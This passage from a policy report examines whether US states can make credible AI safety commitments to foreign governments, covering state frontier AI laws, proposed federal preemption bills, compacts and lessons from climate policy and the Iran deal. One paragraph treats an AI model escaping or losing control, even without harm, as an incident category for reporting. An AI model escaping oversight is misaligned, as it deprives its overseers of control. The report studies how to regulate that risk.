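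These rulings do not undo Shubb's, because New York was charging foreign companies for what they had done in other countries, while California was regulating companies that operate in California. A state AI law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulated only companies that operate in that state.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies for climate damage. The Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026 and may rule soon. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reported that a majority of justices seemed doubtful about Boulder's case. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reported that some justices also questioned the companies' broadest constitutional arguments. A narrow ruling based on air pollution law would matter little for AI, but a broad ruling that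 states cannot make companies pay for harm that crosses borders could also affect state laws on AI accidents.

### New partners in 2026

California signed six memoranda with foreign governments between 22 September and 3 December 2026. Newsom and Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez signed the first, which covers clean energy, battery storage, carbon markets and methane, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump undermines America’s alliances and energy security* (2026). It lasts five years, according to Sandra M.G.'s *Acuerdo climático España-California* (2026). The other five are with Finland, Portugal, Poland, Mexico's environment ministry and Mexico City.

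These agreements mainly keep officials in contact. The memorandum with Mexico's ministry provides for exchanges of experts, technical help and training, and the one with Mexico City is non-binding, according to the Governor of California's *California deepens its climate cooperation with Mexico through two new partnerships* (2026). Promises to exchange experts are easy to keep and make little difference to emissions by themselves. They can lead to something larger, since the Québec market grew out of years of talks between officials. Newsom will leave office long before the agreement with Spain runs out, so whether these contacts continue will depend mostly on his successor.

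### How far does the climate record apply to AI?

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever state emits it, so each state's cuts help no matter how many others refuse to join. Some AI safety measures work the same way. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and that following state safety rules cuts it to 1%. Without the rules, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year. If nine of the ten developers follow them, it falls to 0.11, close to the 0.1 expected if all ten do.

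The benefits of a halt do not add up in this way. If nine developers agree not to train a dangerous kind of model and the tenth trains it, the model still gets built, perhaps a few months later. So states could do useful work on accident prevention and incident reporting even if others refused to take part, but they could not fulfil part (d) of the sample agreement unless they covered every developer able to carry out the training.

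Covering most AI developers takes far fewer states than covering most emissions. California accounts for less than 7% of the country's energy-related carbon dioxide, and even 24 governors could not deliver the national target. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to nearly the same companies. Relying on so few states also makes the coverage more fragile. Montana's departure from the Climate Alliance had a tiny effect on national emissions, but if California repealed SB 53, no state would require reports from the leading developers until New York's law takes effect in January.

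Companies can also avoid a state's rules by moving their operations. Under carbon policies, a factory can leave California and pollute elsewhere, though a cement works is hard to move. An AI developer can rent computers in another state without moving its staff, but California's SB 53 is harder to avoid this way because it applies to the developer rather than the data center.

Outsiders can estimate emissions quite well, because burning a tonne of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide and companies keep records of the fuel they buy and sell. In 2025 the federal government failed to send the UN its annual emissions inventory, but an environmental group obtained the figures through a public records request and published them. Rhodium also makes its own estimates from energy data. Outsiders have no comparable way to check AI training, because electricity use is a poor guide to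 what a data centre is computing. A foreign government could therefore confirm that California had cut its emissions, but not that a California company had declared all of its training runs.

Washington also has stronger tools against states in AI than in climate policy. To challenge state climate policy, it needed a vote in Congress or court cases that took months or years. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Such a letter cannot repeal a state safety law, but export controls could stop a state from helping a foreign government. These controls can cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled information to a foreign official as an export. California might therefore need a federal licence to show British inspectors the details of a dangerous model.

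### Has any state made an AI pledge abroad?

No US state appears to have promised a foreign government anything specific about AI safety. The closest is a memorandum that California and Denmark signed on 22 August 2025. According to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech*, officials said it would largely focus on green energy, sustainability and AI, and the Danish foreign minister called it his country's most comprehensive agreement with any American state.

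The Governments of Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) contains little about AI. It mentions AI once, in the introduction, where the two governments say they give priority to developing new technologies and recognise the need for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy digital future". The areas for cooperation include emerging technologies, technology policy and cyber resilience, and the possible activities include talks on technology governance. Neither government has to test a model or share an incident report. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, leaves each side full discretion, and lets either one end it by written notice.

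Scoville found several agreements between US states and Chinese national, provincial and city authorities to promote the transfer of technology, including information technology and semiconductors. Most appear to have begun as Chinese proposals and gone ahead without federal approval or publication. A state that competes for foreign investment in AI may give unreliable assurances about AI safety.

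Foreign governments are interested in working with California. According to the Piedmont Exedra, the European Union opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 and sent a technology envoy, Gerard de Graaf, who has tried to coordinate with the state on AI laws. But as Lenhart (2025) points out in *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?*, states lack the foreign policy staff and technical bodies that the federal government has used to shape international standards. She also argues that states have an advantage because they bring laws to the talks, while federal officials have often brought only principles. She proposes a joint body to represent states in international standards organisations and develop common rules. It would probably not need the consent of Congress if, like the tax commission, it only made recommendations that each state could ignore.

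There is no AI equivalent of the Climate Alliance yet, and governors as a group have not asked for one. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for a federal framework to deal with national AI risks while states protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). Under that division, frontier safety would fall mainly to the federal government. The Governor of California's summary of the state's November proposals for tougher rules does not mention a foreign partner either.

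A state that wanted to go further could lawfully promise some parts of the sample agreement. Suppose California offered Britain the following, without asking Congress:

- **Notification:** California passes on what developers have published about their models. This needs no new power and would almost certainly be lawful.
- **Inspection:** British experts join California's own inspectors as observers, if the legislature creates such inspections. This would probably satisfy the Compact Clause as long as California decided who came and could stop the visits.
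- **Incident reporting:** each government sends the other a summary of serious incidents. The Québec ruling supports this, provided that either side can stop. California would first have to add foreign governments to SB 53's list of recipients.
- **Halt:** the two governments decide together whether a company must stop training. This would give a foreign government a share in a power over an American company, and a court would probably require the consent of Congress.

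California could keep the decision to halt for itself and promise only to consult Britain first. That would be easier to defend in court, but Britain could not hold California to the promise.

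## How do foreign governments read divided American signals?

Foreign governments have more reason to fear a change of president than a state that resists federal policy. Disputes between Washington and the states can still help them judge a deal, because support from a governor of the opposition party is some evidence that the deal would survive the next election. This idea comes mostly from research on national politicians and threats of war, so applying it to governors and AI involves some guesswork.

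### The advantage of tied hands

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". If foreign negotiators can see that a law prevents the American delegation from conceding more, they have to accept less or leave without an agreement. Schelling added that the tactic can end in deadlock.

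Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one and with the people at home whose support the deal needs at the other. Putnam called the set of deals those people would accept the leader's "win-set". A small win-set gives a leader leverage abroad but makes the talks more likely to fail.

Suppose China and the United States are negotiating the sample agreement's reporting deadline. China would accept any deadline up to 96 hours and Washington any deadline of 48 hours or more, so splitting the difference gives 72. If American opponents would block anything shorter than 72 hours, the midpoint of the possible deals moves to 84, which suits Washington better. If the opponents insisted on at least 100 hours, there would be no deal.

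American negotiators can gain leverage by pointing to possible opposition in the Senate. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A governor's objection is less useful, because Congress could override most state laws that conflicted with an AI agreement. If told that California would never allow something, a Chinese negotiator could reply that the federal government could overrule the state. The tactic would work better for duties that Congress cannot impose on states, such as having state police escort inspectors.

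Putnam's account still has a place for governors, because he used "ratification" for any decision at home that is needed to "endorse or implement" a deal. His example was labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. A state agency that withheld its records from inspectors would be doing much the same. But foreign diplomats can count Senate votes before the United States takes on a treaty obligation, while governors can refuse to cooperate years later, when an official first asks them for something.

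Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to break its promise, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the support at home to keep it. He warned that a government may claim it was unable to keep a promise when it chose not to. George W. Bush's failure to obtain a review for Medellín was an involuntary defection.

Washington's campaign against state AI laws makes it harder to believe the excuse that it cannot control the states. The Justice Department has gone to court against a Minnesota ban on fake nude images. If a state later kept foreign inspectors out of its data centres and the department did nothing, other countries could reasonably conclude that Washington did not mind.

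Putnam's most encouraging case is the 1978 summit of rich countries in Bonn. West Germany promised extra spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Congress had been blocking that change, and the other leaders worried that Carter could not deliver. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before he did, so he could have broken his promise after they had kept theirs, but he lifted the controls.

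In Putnam's view, the Bonn deal held partly because a strong minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. American negotiators sometimes invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. On AI, the domestic minority includes several states. A foreign government that pressed Washington for incident reports would have allies in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws require developers to report incidents or soon will. Members of Congress could be allies too, but they cannot yet point to a working law of their own.

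### Public promises and opposition support

A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may suffer politically at home. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon called this harm "audience costs" and argued that it grows as a public confrontation goes on. A leader who expects this harm has less reason to bluff, so the other side can learn from the threat. The same reasoning might apply to a public promise about AI.

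If a president abandoned an AI agreement, voters would have no reason to blame governors. Voters can punish governors for breaking their own pledges to foreign partners, but only while those governors still have political careers, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governors can still increase the political damage to a president who breaks a promise by telling voters about it, and a governor whose officials receive incident reports may have better evidence of a breach than most members of Congress.

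Audience costs, the punishment leaders face at home for backing down from threats, may be smaller than the theory requires. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, Schultz (1999) asked why voters would punish a leader for bluffing when bluffing is sometimes sensible. In past crises, leaders seldom seem to have worried much about this punishment, and authoritarian governments have often not considered it when judging a democracy's threats.

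Party loyalty gives foreign governments another reason to doubt American commitments. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview with the political scientist Rachel Myrick, describes an experiment on American voters. Half imagined that Kamala Harris had won the presidency and half that Donald Trump had, and all read how the president handled a crisis with an adversary. People tended to approve of their own party's president and to disapprove of the same policy from the other party's. Voters who think like this are unlikely to punish their own president for leaving an agreement.

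The opposition can give foreign governments information that voters do not. Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998) models a crisis in which the government and the opposition party both publicly declare whether they support using force. An opposition party wants to win the next election, so it usually has reasons to criticise the government. If it backs a threat anyway, the foreign rival learns that the threat is probably serious. In the model, adding an opposition party made war less likely because the rival was better informed.

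Schultz's 1999 article tested a related prediction on military disputes between 1816 and 1980. Countries were less likely to respond with military action when the threat came from a democracy, and the difference was about as large as that between threats from minor and major powers. Schultz tentatively ruled out the possibility that democracies had picked targets that were unlikely to resist. He compared democracies with other countries, not federations with unitary states. He also studied threats that leaders must act on soon, whereas an AI agreement would have to last for years.

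Opposition governors, like opposition legislators, have something to gain from attacking the president, but their support for a deal is weaker evidence in some respects. Senators can question officials about a treaty in private, while a governor may know only what the newspapers have reported. A governor may also like a deal because it would bring data centres to the state, in which case a foreign partner learns little about the party as a whole. But governors know whether their own agencies could do the work a deal requires, and some become president. Four of the five presidents between 1977 and 2009 had been governors. Support from a governor with a real chance of winning the next presidential election is close to direct evidence of what that governor would do as president.

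A governor can limit federal policy as well as comment on it. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, modelled an opposition that controls political resources and can therefore limit what the government does, and applied the model to the undeclared naval war between the United States and France in 1798. A governor who runs a police force and several regulators fits this description better than a senator in the minority. When a governor objects to an agreement, a foreign government has to ask whether the agreement needs that governor's help. If it does not, the objection is only evidence of the opposition's views.

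In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin studied American sanctions, food aid, the choice between treaties and executive agreements, and the creation of the European Union. She concluded that a legislature with a regular, established role strengthens a country's commitments, even when it quarrels with the executive. If she is right, governors add little to American promises at present, because they have no regular part in making them, and press conferences and lawsuits are no substitute. The German arrangement, in which Land officials examine draft treaties, is closer to the kind of role she describes.

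### A worked example

A foreign government can factor a governor's support into its calculation of whether to sign a deal. Let B be what it gains if the other side keeps the deal, L what it loses if the other side cheats, and p the chance that the deal lasts. Its expected gain from signing is pB − (1 − p)L, which is zero or more when p is at least L/(B + L). If B = 3 and L = 6, p must be at least two thirds for the government to break even.

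Suppose the government initially gives an American deal a 50% chance of lasting. That is below the two-thirds chance it needs, so it would not sign. Now suppose opposition governors endorse 60% of the deals that will last and 20% of those that will not. These figures, like the payoffs, are invented.

Out of 100 such deals, 50 will last. The governors endorse 30 of those and 10 of the other 50. Of the 40 endorsed deals, 30 last, so an endorsement raises the estimated chance that a deal will last from one half to three quarters, which is enough to justify signing. Of the 60 deals without an endorsement, only 20 last, so the estimate falls to one third.

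The foreign government would gain 30 × 3 − 10 × 6 = 30 units by signing only the endorsed deals, and lose 150 by signing all 100. If it signs only the endorsed deals, a quarter of them still fail, and it turns down 20 others that would have lasted.

The result depends on how selective the governors are. Starting from even odds, this government should sign only if governors are at least twice as likely to endorse a lasting deal as a short-lived one. If they endorsed half of the short-lived deals, perhaps in return for federal money, an endorsement would raise the estimated chance that the deal lasts only to about 55%. If they opposed everything the president did, foreign governments would learn nothing from their opposition.

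An endorsement from a habitual critic is rare but informative. Suppose a governor endorses only 5% of lasting deals and 2% of short-lived ones. An endorsement then raises the estimated chance that a deal will last from 50% to about 71%, while silence lowers it only to 49%. Further endorsements help only if governors judge independently. At the original rates, one endorsement would raise the estimate to 75% and a second, independent one would raise it to 90%. If the second governor merely followed the first, the estimate would stay at 75%.

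Verification can make a foreign government willing to sign without knowing the governors' opinion. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to halve the loss, L would fall to 3 and the threshold to one half. The foreign government would then be just willing to sign before any governor had spoken.

### What surveys find about American reliability

Survey experiments give some idea of how much American division matters to foreigners. Myrick's *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (2022) reports one from October 2018, in which 2,008 British adults were randomly assigned to three groups. One group read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, another read that members of the two parties increasingly dislike each other, and the third read neither. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States from 1 to 7.

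The table shows how much each text changed the average rating. Myrick reversed the scores of negatively worded statements, so a minus sign always means a worse opinion of the United States.

| Statement about the United States | After reading about policy disagreement | After reading about mutual dislike |
|---|---|---|
| It would come to Britain's aid | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| It keeps its commitments to other countries | −0.03 | −0.03 |
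| Britain should join it in future agreements | −0.18* | −0.03 |
| It will be a reliable partner in future | −0.22* | −0.08 |
| It does what is right in world politics | −0.20* | −0.08 |
| Britain should look to it for leadership | −0.17 | +0.01 |

*Statistically significant at the usual 5% level.*

The effects are small. Reading about policy disagreement made people about 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner. Opinions were already poor, since most people in the third group thought the country no longer kept its commitments. A short text was unlikely to change much because people had been hearing about the subject for years.

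The pattern of the effects matters more than their size. Division did not clearly reduce people's trust in existing American commitments, but it made them warier of new ones, and every AI safety agreement would be new. Policy disagreement also did more damage than mutual dislike, so a governor who wants different AI rules from the president should worry foreigners more than one who insults the president but wants the same rules.

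The experiment surveyed voters rather than officials, and only in one friendly country. Myrick's earlier summary of the project, in *Featured Graduate Student Research*, described a second experiment on 150 members of Parliament that also found negative effects. She left it out of the 2022 article, where she wrote that it was unclear whether policymakers would react more or less strongly than the public.

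For *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024), Myrick and Wang surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China in March 2022. Half read a text about American polarization, adapted from the *People's Daily*, that mentioned the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Those readers were no more likely than the others to want a more assertive policy towards the United States, nor did they expect the country to become weaker or less active abroad. Myrick and Wang also examined how eight rival governments behaved after the Capitol attack. Their hostility towards the United States rose slightly for up to two weeks, mostly as mockery and criticism.

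These results bear only indirectly on agreements, because Myrick and Wang asked whether division tempts rivals to push harder, not whether it makes them doubt that the United States will keep its agreements. A Chinese official could expect the United States to remain just as powerful and still think that its next president would abandon a deal.

A change of governing party may not repair the damage. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* summarises work by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin on how foreigners view American reliability, including its nuclear promises. They found that polarization among the American public undermined trust whether Republicans or Democrats held the White House or Congress. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the finding is hard to compare with the British result.

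Polarization can also push presidents towards weaker kinds of promise. Myrick cites research showing that the Senate has rejected or delayed treaties more often as it has become more divided. A president who expects a treaty to fail there is more likely to use an executive agreement or a political commitment instead.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Myrick used the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a case study of how polarization affects foreign policy. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty.

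Republicans gave Iran a clear signal that a nuclear deal might not last. In March 2015, before the talks ended, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". No Republican senator supported the finished deal, and Democrats blocked a resolution against it that September. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's main limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019.

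States also had a small part in the Iran nuclear deal. More than two dozen had laws barring their pension funds or agencies from dealing with companies that did business in Iran. The deal required the United States to take appropriate steps if a state law prevented it from lifting sanctions as agreed, and to encourage state officials to take account of the new policy. Republican governors wrote to Obama that they would keep their laws. In 2016 the State Department asked all the governors to reconsider such laws, and Greg Abbott of Texas publicly refused.

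None of this ended the deal. Iran's main complaint about slow relief was that foreign banks still feared the remaining federal sanctions. The governors' refusals were more useful as information, because the governors belonged to the same party as the president who later withdrew from the deal. An Iranian diplomat would have learned more by reading Abbott's answer as a forecast of Republican policy than by worrying about the Texas pension funds.

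The threshold formula suggests one possible reason Iran went ahead despite the warnings. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, soon after Iran had done its part, and Iran could later rebuild what it had given up, so its loss if the other side cheated was fairly small. With B = 3 and L = 1, a country should sign if it thinks the deal has at least a one in four chance of lasting.

An AI agreement could be much riskier. A country that halts a training run while a rival secretly continues may never recover the lost time, whereas a country that only sends notices of its runs can stop sending them at any time and will have lost little. Partners would therefore need much stronger evidence that the United States would keep its commitments before they agreed to halt runs under part (d) of the sample agreement than before they agreed to send notices under part (a).

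The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal made later talks harder. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials said they could not give one. Myrick records that Wendy Sherman, who had led the American negotiators in 2015, warned after the withdrawal that other countries would have "less reason to trust Washington on future deals". Other countries still make deals with Washington, but the AI incident channel that China agreed to in September 2026 is the kind a wary partner would choose, because Beijing would lose little if it ended.

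### What foreign governments have said about American AI policy

Xi Jinping's public remarks on AI at the September summit were about what national governments should do. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries could and should keep AI "always under human control". Trump had earlier posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Two days later, his government agreed to the incident channel. China's standing complaint about American controls on chip exports also concerns federal policy. So a Chinese official could find conflicting signals from the president alone.

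Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact depends on the US president. No US state has a seat at the G20, so even if every governor supported the compact, Britain would still need a president willing to join it.

The European Union and Denmark have also dealt with California directly, but both were seeking cooperation for its own sake, not assessing whether the states would help or hinder the federal government in keeping a promise.

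Some analysts think that outsiders pay the states too little attention. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, wrote that people "in some quarters" had long seen American technology policy as permissive and sclerotic, and that this view had hidden a dramatic change in the states. He did not say which governments held that view, and he was writing before California passed SB 53. Wu similarly complains that American debates treat the AI race with China as a contest between two national governments. Both write from the United States, so their accounts are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing, Brussels or London believe.

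Silence about the states in official statements would be weak evidence that foreign governments are ignoring them. Diplomats usually avoid commenting on another country's internal disputes, and a joint statement contains only what both sides were willing to publish. An embassy could be following the fight over preemption closely without its ambassador mentioning it.

In late 2026, the three states that have passed frontier AI laws all have Democratic governors, and Schultz's reasoning suggests that foreign governments could treat those laws as evidence of what a Democratic president might keep. A law is better evidence than a speech because a governor has to defend it against the companies it regulates. If Trump signed an agreement on incident reporting, other countries would have good reason to think that his opponents would not scrap it. The National Governors Association, which includes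 both parties, also wants a federal framework, though that does not show support for any particular deal.

The evidence is thinner for the harder parts of the sample agreement. California's proposed shutdown power suggests that some leading Democrats would accept a power to halt, but a shutdown ordered by a governor is very different from one that China has helped to decide. None of the three laws shows how Democrats would react to foreign inspectors in an American data centre.

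Congress will soon give foreign governments better evidence of whether American commitments will last. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects that the result could bring tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. Unlike governors, the new majorities can vote on an agreement or on the statute that implements it. If many Democrats supported an agreement that Trump had signed, a foreign partner would have evidence of support from both parties, which Iran did not have for the 2015 nuclear deal.

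## Would one federal AI standard make American promises more credible?

One federal AI standard would make American promises more credible if it gave developers duties that the federal government could promise abroad, but less credible if it only cancelled state rules. The leading bill in Congress would require incident reports and let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model, but it would also end state laws that could still require reports if federal officials lost interest.

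### The case for one rule

To learn what American developers must do, British officials now have to read three state laws with different deadlines and guess what a fourth legislature might add. Under a single standard, they could read one statute, and an American delegation could offer to change it in return for concessions. A single standard matters most for maximum commitments, such as a promise to accept British safety tests, which Illinois can now undermine by requiring its own audit.

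A single federal standard would also prevent individual states from unexpectedly passing laws that conflict with an AI agreement. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of passing such a law each year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 92%. If only five states host enough developers and data centres to matter, the chance falls to about 22%, which would still worry a partner that has halted its own training runs. Washington could usually defeat such a law in court, but a clear ban in advance would avoid the delay.

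The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 treated AI development as a matter of foreign policy and national security that states should not regulate. A good argument for this is that a model trained in California can help an attacker in Poland, and only federal agencies have the intelligence needed to judge some of the dangers. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, opposed a general ban on state AI laws but thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, because it is a national industry in which the federal government is building unusual expertise.

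The claim would be more convincing to foreign governments if Washington had a policy to replace the states' rules. The same administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Calling a subject foreign policy does not displace state law, so Congress would still have to act.

### The case for keeping state laws

The United States cannot reliably promise incident reports that no law requires. If Congress displaced state AI laws without replacing them, the country could promise foreign developers that states would not regulate their AI, but it could not promise other governments any information. Preempting state laws this way might also be unconstitutional, because under *Murphy* a valid preemption law has to regulate private actors.

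State laws also protect against a later reversal of federal policy. As an invented example, suppose a federal reporting rule has a 60% chance of surviving for five years and a similar California law has an 80% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 92%. If the federal rule displaces California's law, the chance is 60%. The real gain from keeping both would be smaller, because California's reports would not automatically reach a foreign government and the same lobbying campaign could defeat both laws. But President Trump ended Biden's reporting order in a day, and California's law is the only one now requiring leading developers to report safety incidents.

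Supporters of a single standard often cite the burden of 50 different rulebooks. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the leading bill, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. For frontier developers, the patchwork consists of three state laws that are mostly the same. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, but most covered narrow uses such as fake sexual images or political advertising.

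### The bills in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law regulating AI. Senators shortened it to five years, exempted laws that apply to all technologies and tied it to broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism: The Right Way to Do Preemption*). In November Republican leaders tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They soon gave up (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*), and Trump signed his December order against state AI laws instead.

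Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives) on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors. In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though states could still regulate what happens after a developer releases one. The limit on state laws and the audit requirement would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a five-year agreement that relied on the audits would outlast them by two years.

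DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The research institute LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it unless it displaced less state law and gave the federal government stronger powers.

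The sponsors made both changes in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. State laws on privacy, child safety, and government purchasing would still apply. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

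The narrower wording leaves some doubt about whether the bill would block existing laws. The summary describes a bar on "new substantive obligations" but names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Before relying on the bill, a foreign government would want to know whether California could still enforce SB 53.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. Bills that this Congress does not pass will die when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan's party will then control both chambers, though Trump could veto a bill that left state laws in place. Klaassen and colleagues think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the differences between state rules.

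### What Washington could promise under each bill

The 2025 moratorium would not have provided anything the sample agreement requires. The two later proposals would provide much of what it requires, and the table shows what Congress would still have to add.

| Part of the agreement | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Notification | Published safety frameworks | Public list of large developers | Notice before each large training run |
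| (b) Inspection | Findings of licensed private auditors | Yearly audits, and assessments of the largest developers at least every six months | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| (c) Incident reporting | Reports within 15 days | Reports within 72 hours | Permission to share reports abroad, and an earlier domestic deadline |
| (d) Halt | Lawsuits against developers that break the rules | Temporary halt orders by the Commerce Department | A duty to act on the parties' joint finding |

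Incident reporting is the clearest example of what a federal standard could add. The three state laws would probably not cover an AI escape that caused no harm, but the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as an incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Under the bill, foreign governments would hear about more near misses, which are more useful than reports of disasters they could learn about from the news.

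But the bill requires federal officials to limit access to these reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". State attorneys general may ask to receive them, but the reporting section does not mention foreign governments. An administration that wanted to share a report with Britain would have to argue that British officials qualified, and an unwilling one could cite the same words to refuse. A sentence allowing disclosure under an international agreement would fix this.

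The power to halt a model is the largest advance on current law. The Commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could last 45 days and a final order 90, so a halt could last 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

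Washington could not fully promise part (d) on this basis. Even if the other parties agreed that a training run was dangerous, the secretary would have to reach the same conclusion and defend it at a hearing, perhaps without being able to reveal a partner's intelligence. The bill would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June for that purpose, though they could still send one for other reasons. Partners would get a clearer procedure, and the president would have fewer ways to act outside it.

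A hostile administration could weaken the standard without repealing it. The bill lets the department raise the computation and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The department would have to justify a change and wait at least 180 days, but after a threshold rose, other countries would still hear about fewer developers.

Under one provision, state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for violating the federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If a president stopped enforcing the law, California could still do so. But a state suit would have to wait while the Justice Department pursued the same violation, so a half-hearted federal case could delay it.

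The July bill would protect whistleblowers less than the June draft, which barred employers from punishing staff who reported violations of federal AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. Any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, but a developer ignoring a halt order might not count as an incident. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas the bill reserves for the federal government.

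### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Congress has usually displaced state law on a new technology only when it had a federal rule to put in its place. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress gave a federal commission control of nuclear energy after the Second World War, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after serious reactor accidents in the 1960s. Federal courts later barred states from regulating how companies built and ran reactors, but left many other state laws on nuclear plants in place.

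Aviation followed a similar course. In 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, Congress created a single agency to control the nation's airspace. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting back the federal rules on them. Bullock considers the 1978 change a real but narrow precedent for removing state rules without adding federal ones. States kept their laws on lost luggage, pilots' licences and the land around airports, whereas the 2025 AI moratorium would have covered nearly every state law aimed at the technology.

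Bullock argues that nobody can divide authority over a technology correctly at the start. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales between states only in 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not regulate them. A lawmaker in 1890 could not have drawn that line, because power stations could then serve only customers within a few miles. Bullock proposes that Congress displace only the kinds of state law that its own new rules replace.

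The FRONTIER Act follows that rule more closely than any earlier AI bill. The rule suits companies, which then answer to one set of requirements. It is less good for treaty partners, because it removes the state laws that could take the federal law's place if Washington abandoned it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually displaces state laws after conflicting rules start to multiply but before they become entrenched. California limited car emissions in the early 1960s, but manufacturers asked for a national rule only when New York and Pennsylvania considered their own. In 2016 Congress displaced Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food within a month of its taking effect, because about half the states were considering similar laws.

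State AI laws have not yet conflicted in this way. CSIS found that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that copied industry practice became law. Developers therefore have less reason to accept a strict federal rule in exchange for uniformity. California's November proposals, which include mandatory testing and shutdown orders, could give them a stronger reason.

International inspections also do not require one national standard for an industry. IAEA inspectors deal with a single federal nuclear regulator, but chemical weapons inspectors work without one. Congress gave chemical plants the duties that the Chemical Weapons Convention required and otherwise left them under the usual mix of federal and state rules.

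### A federal minimum that states may exceed

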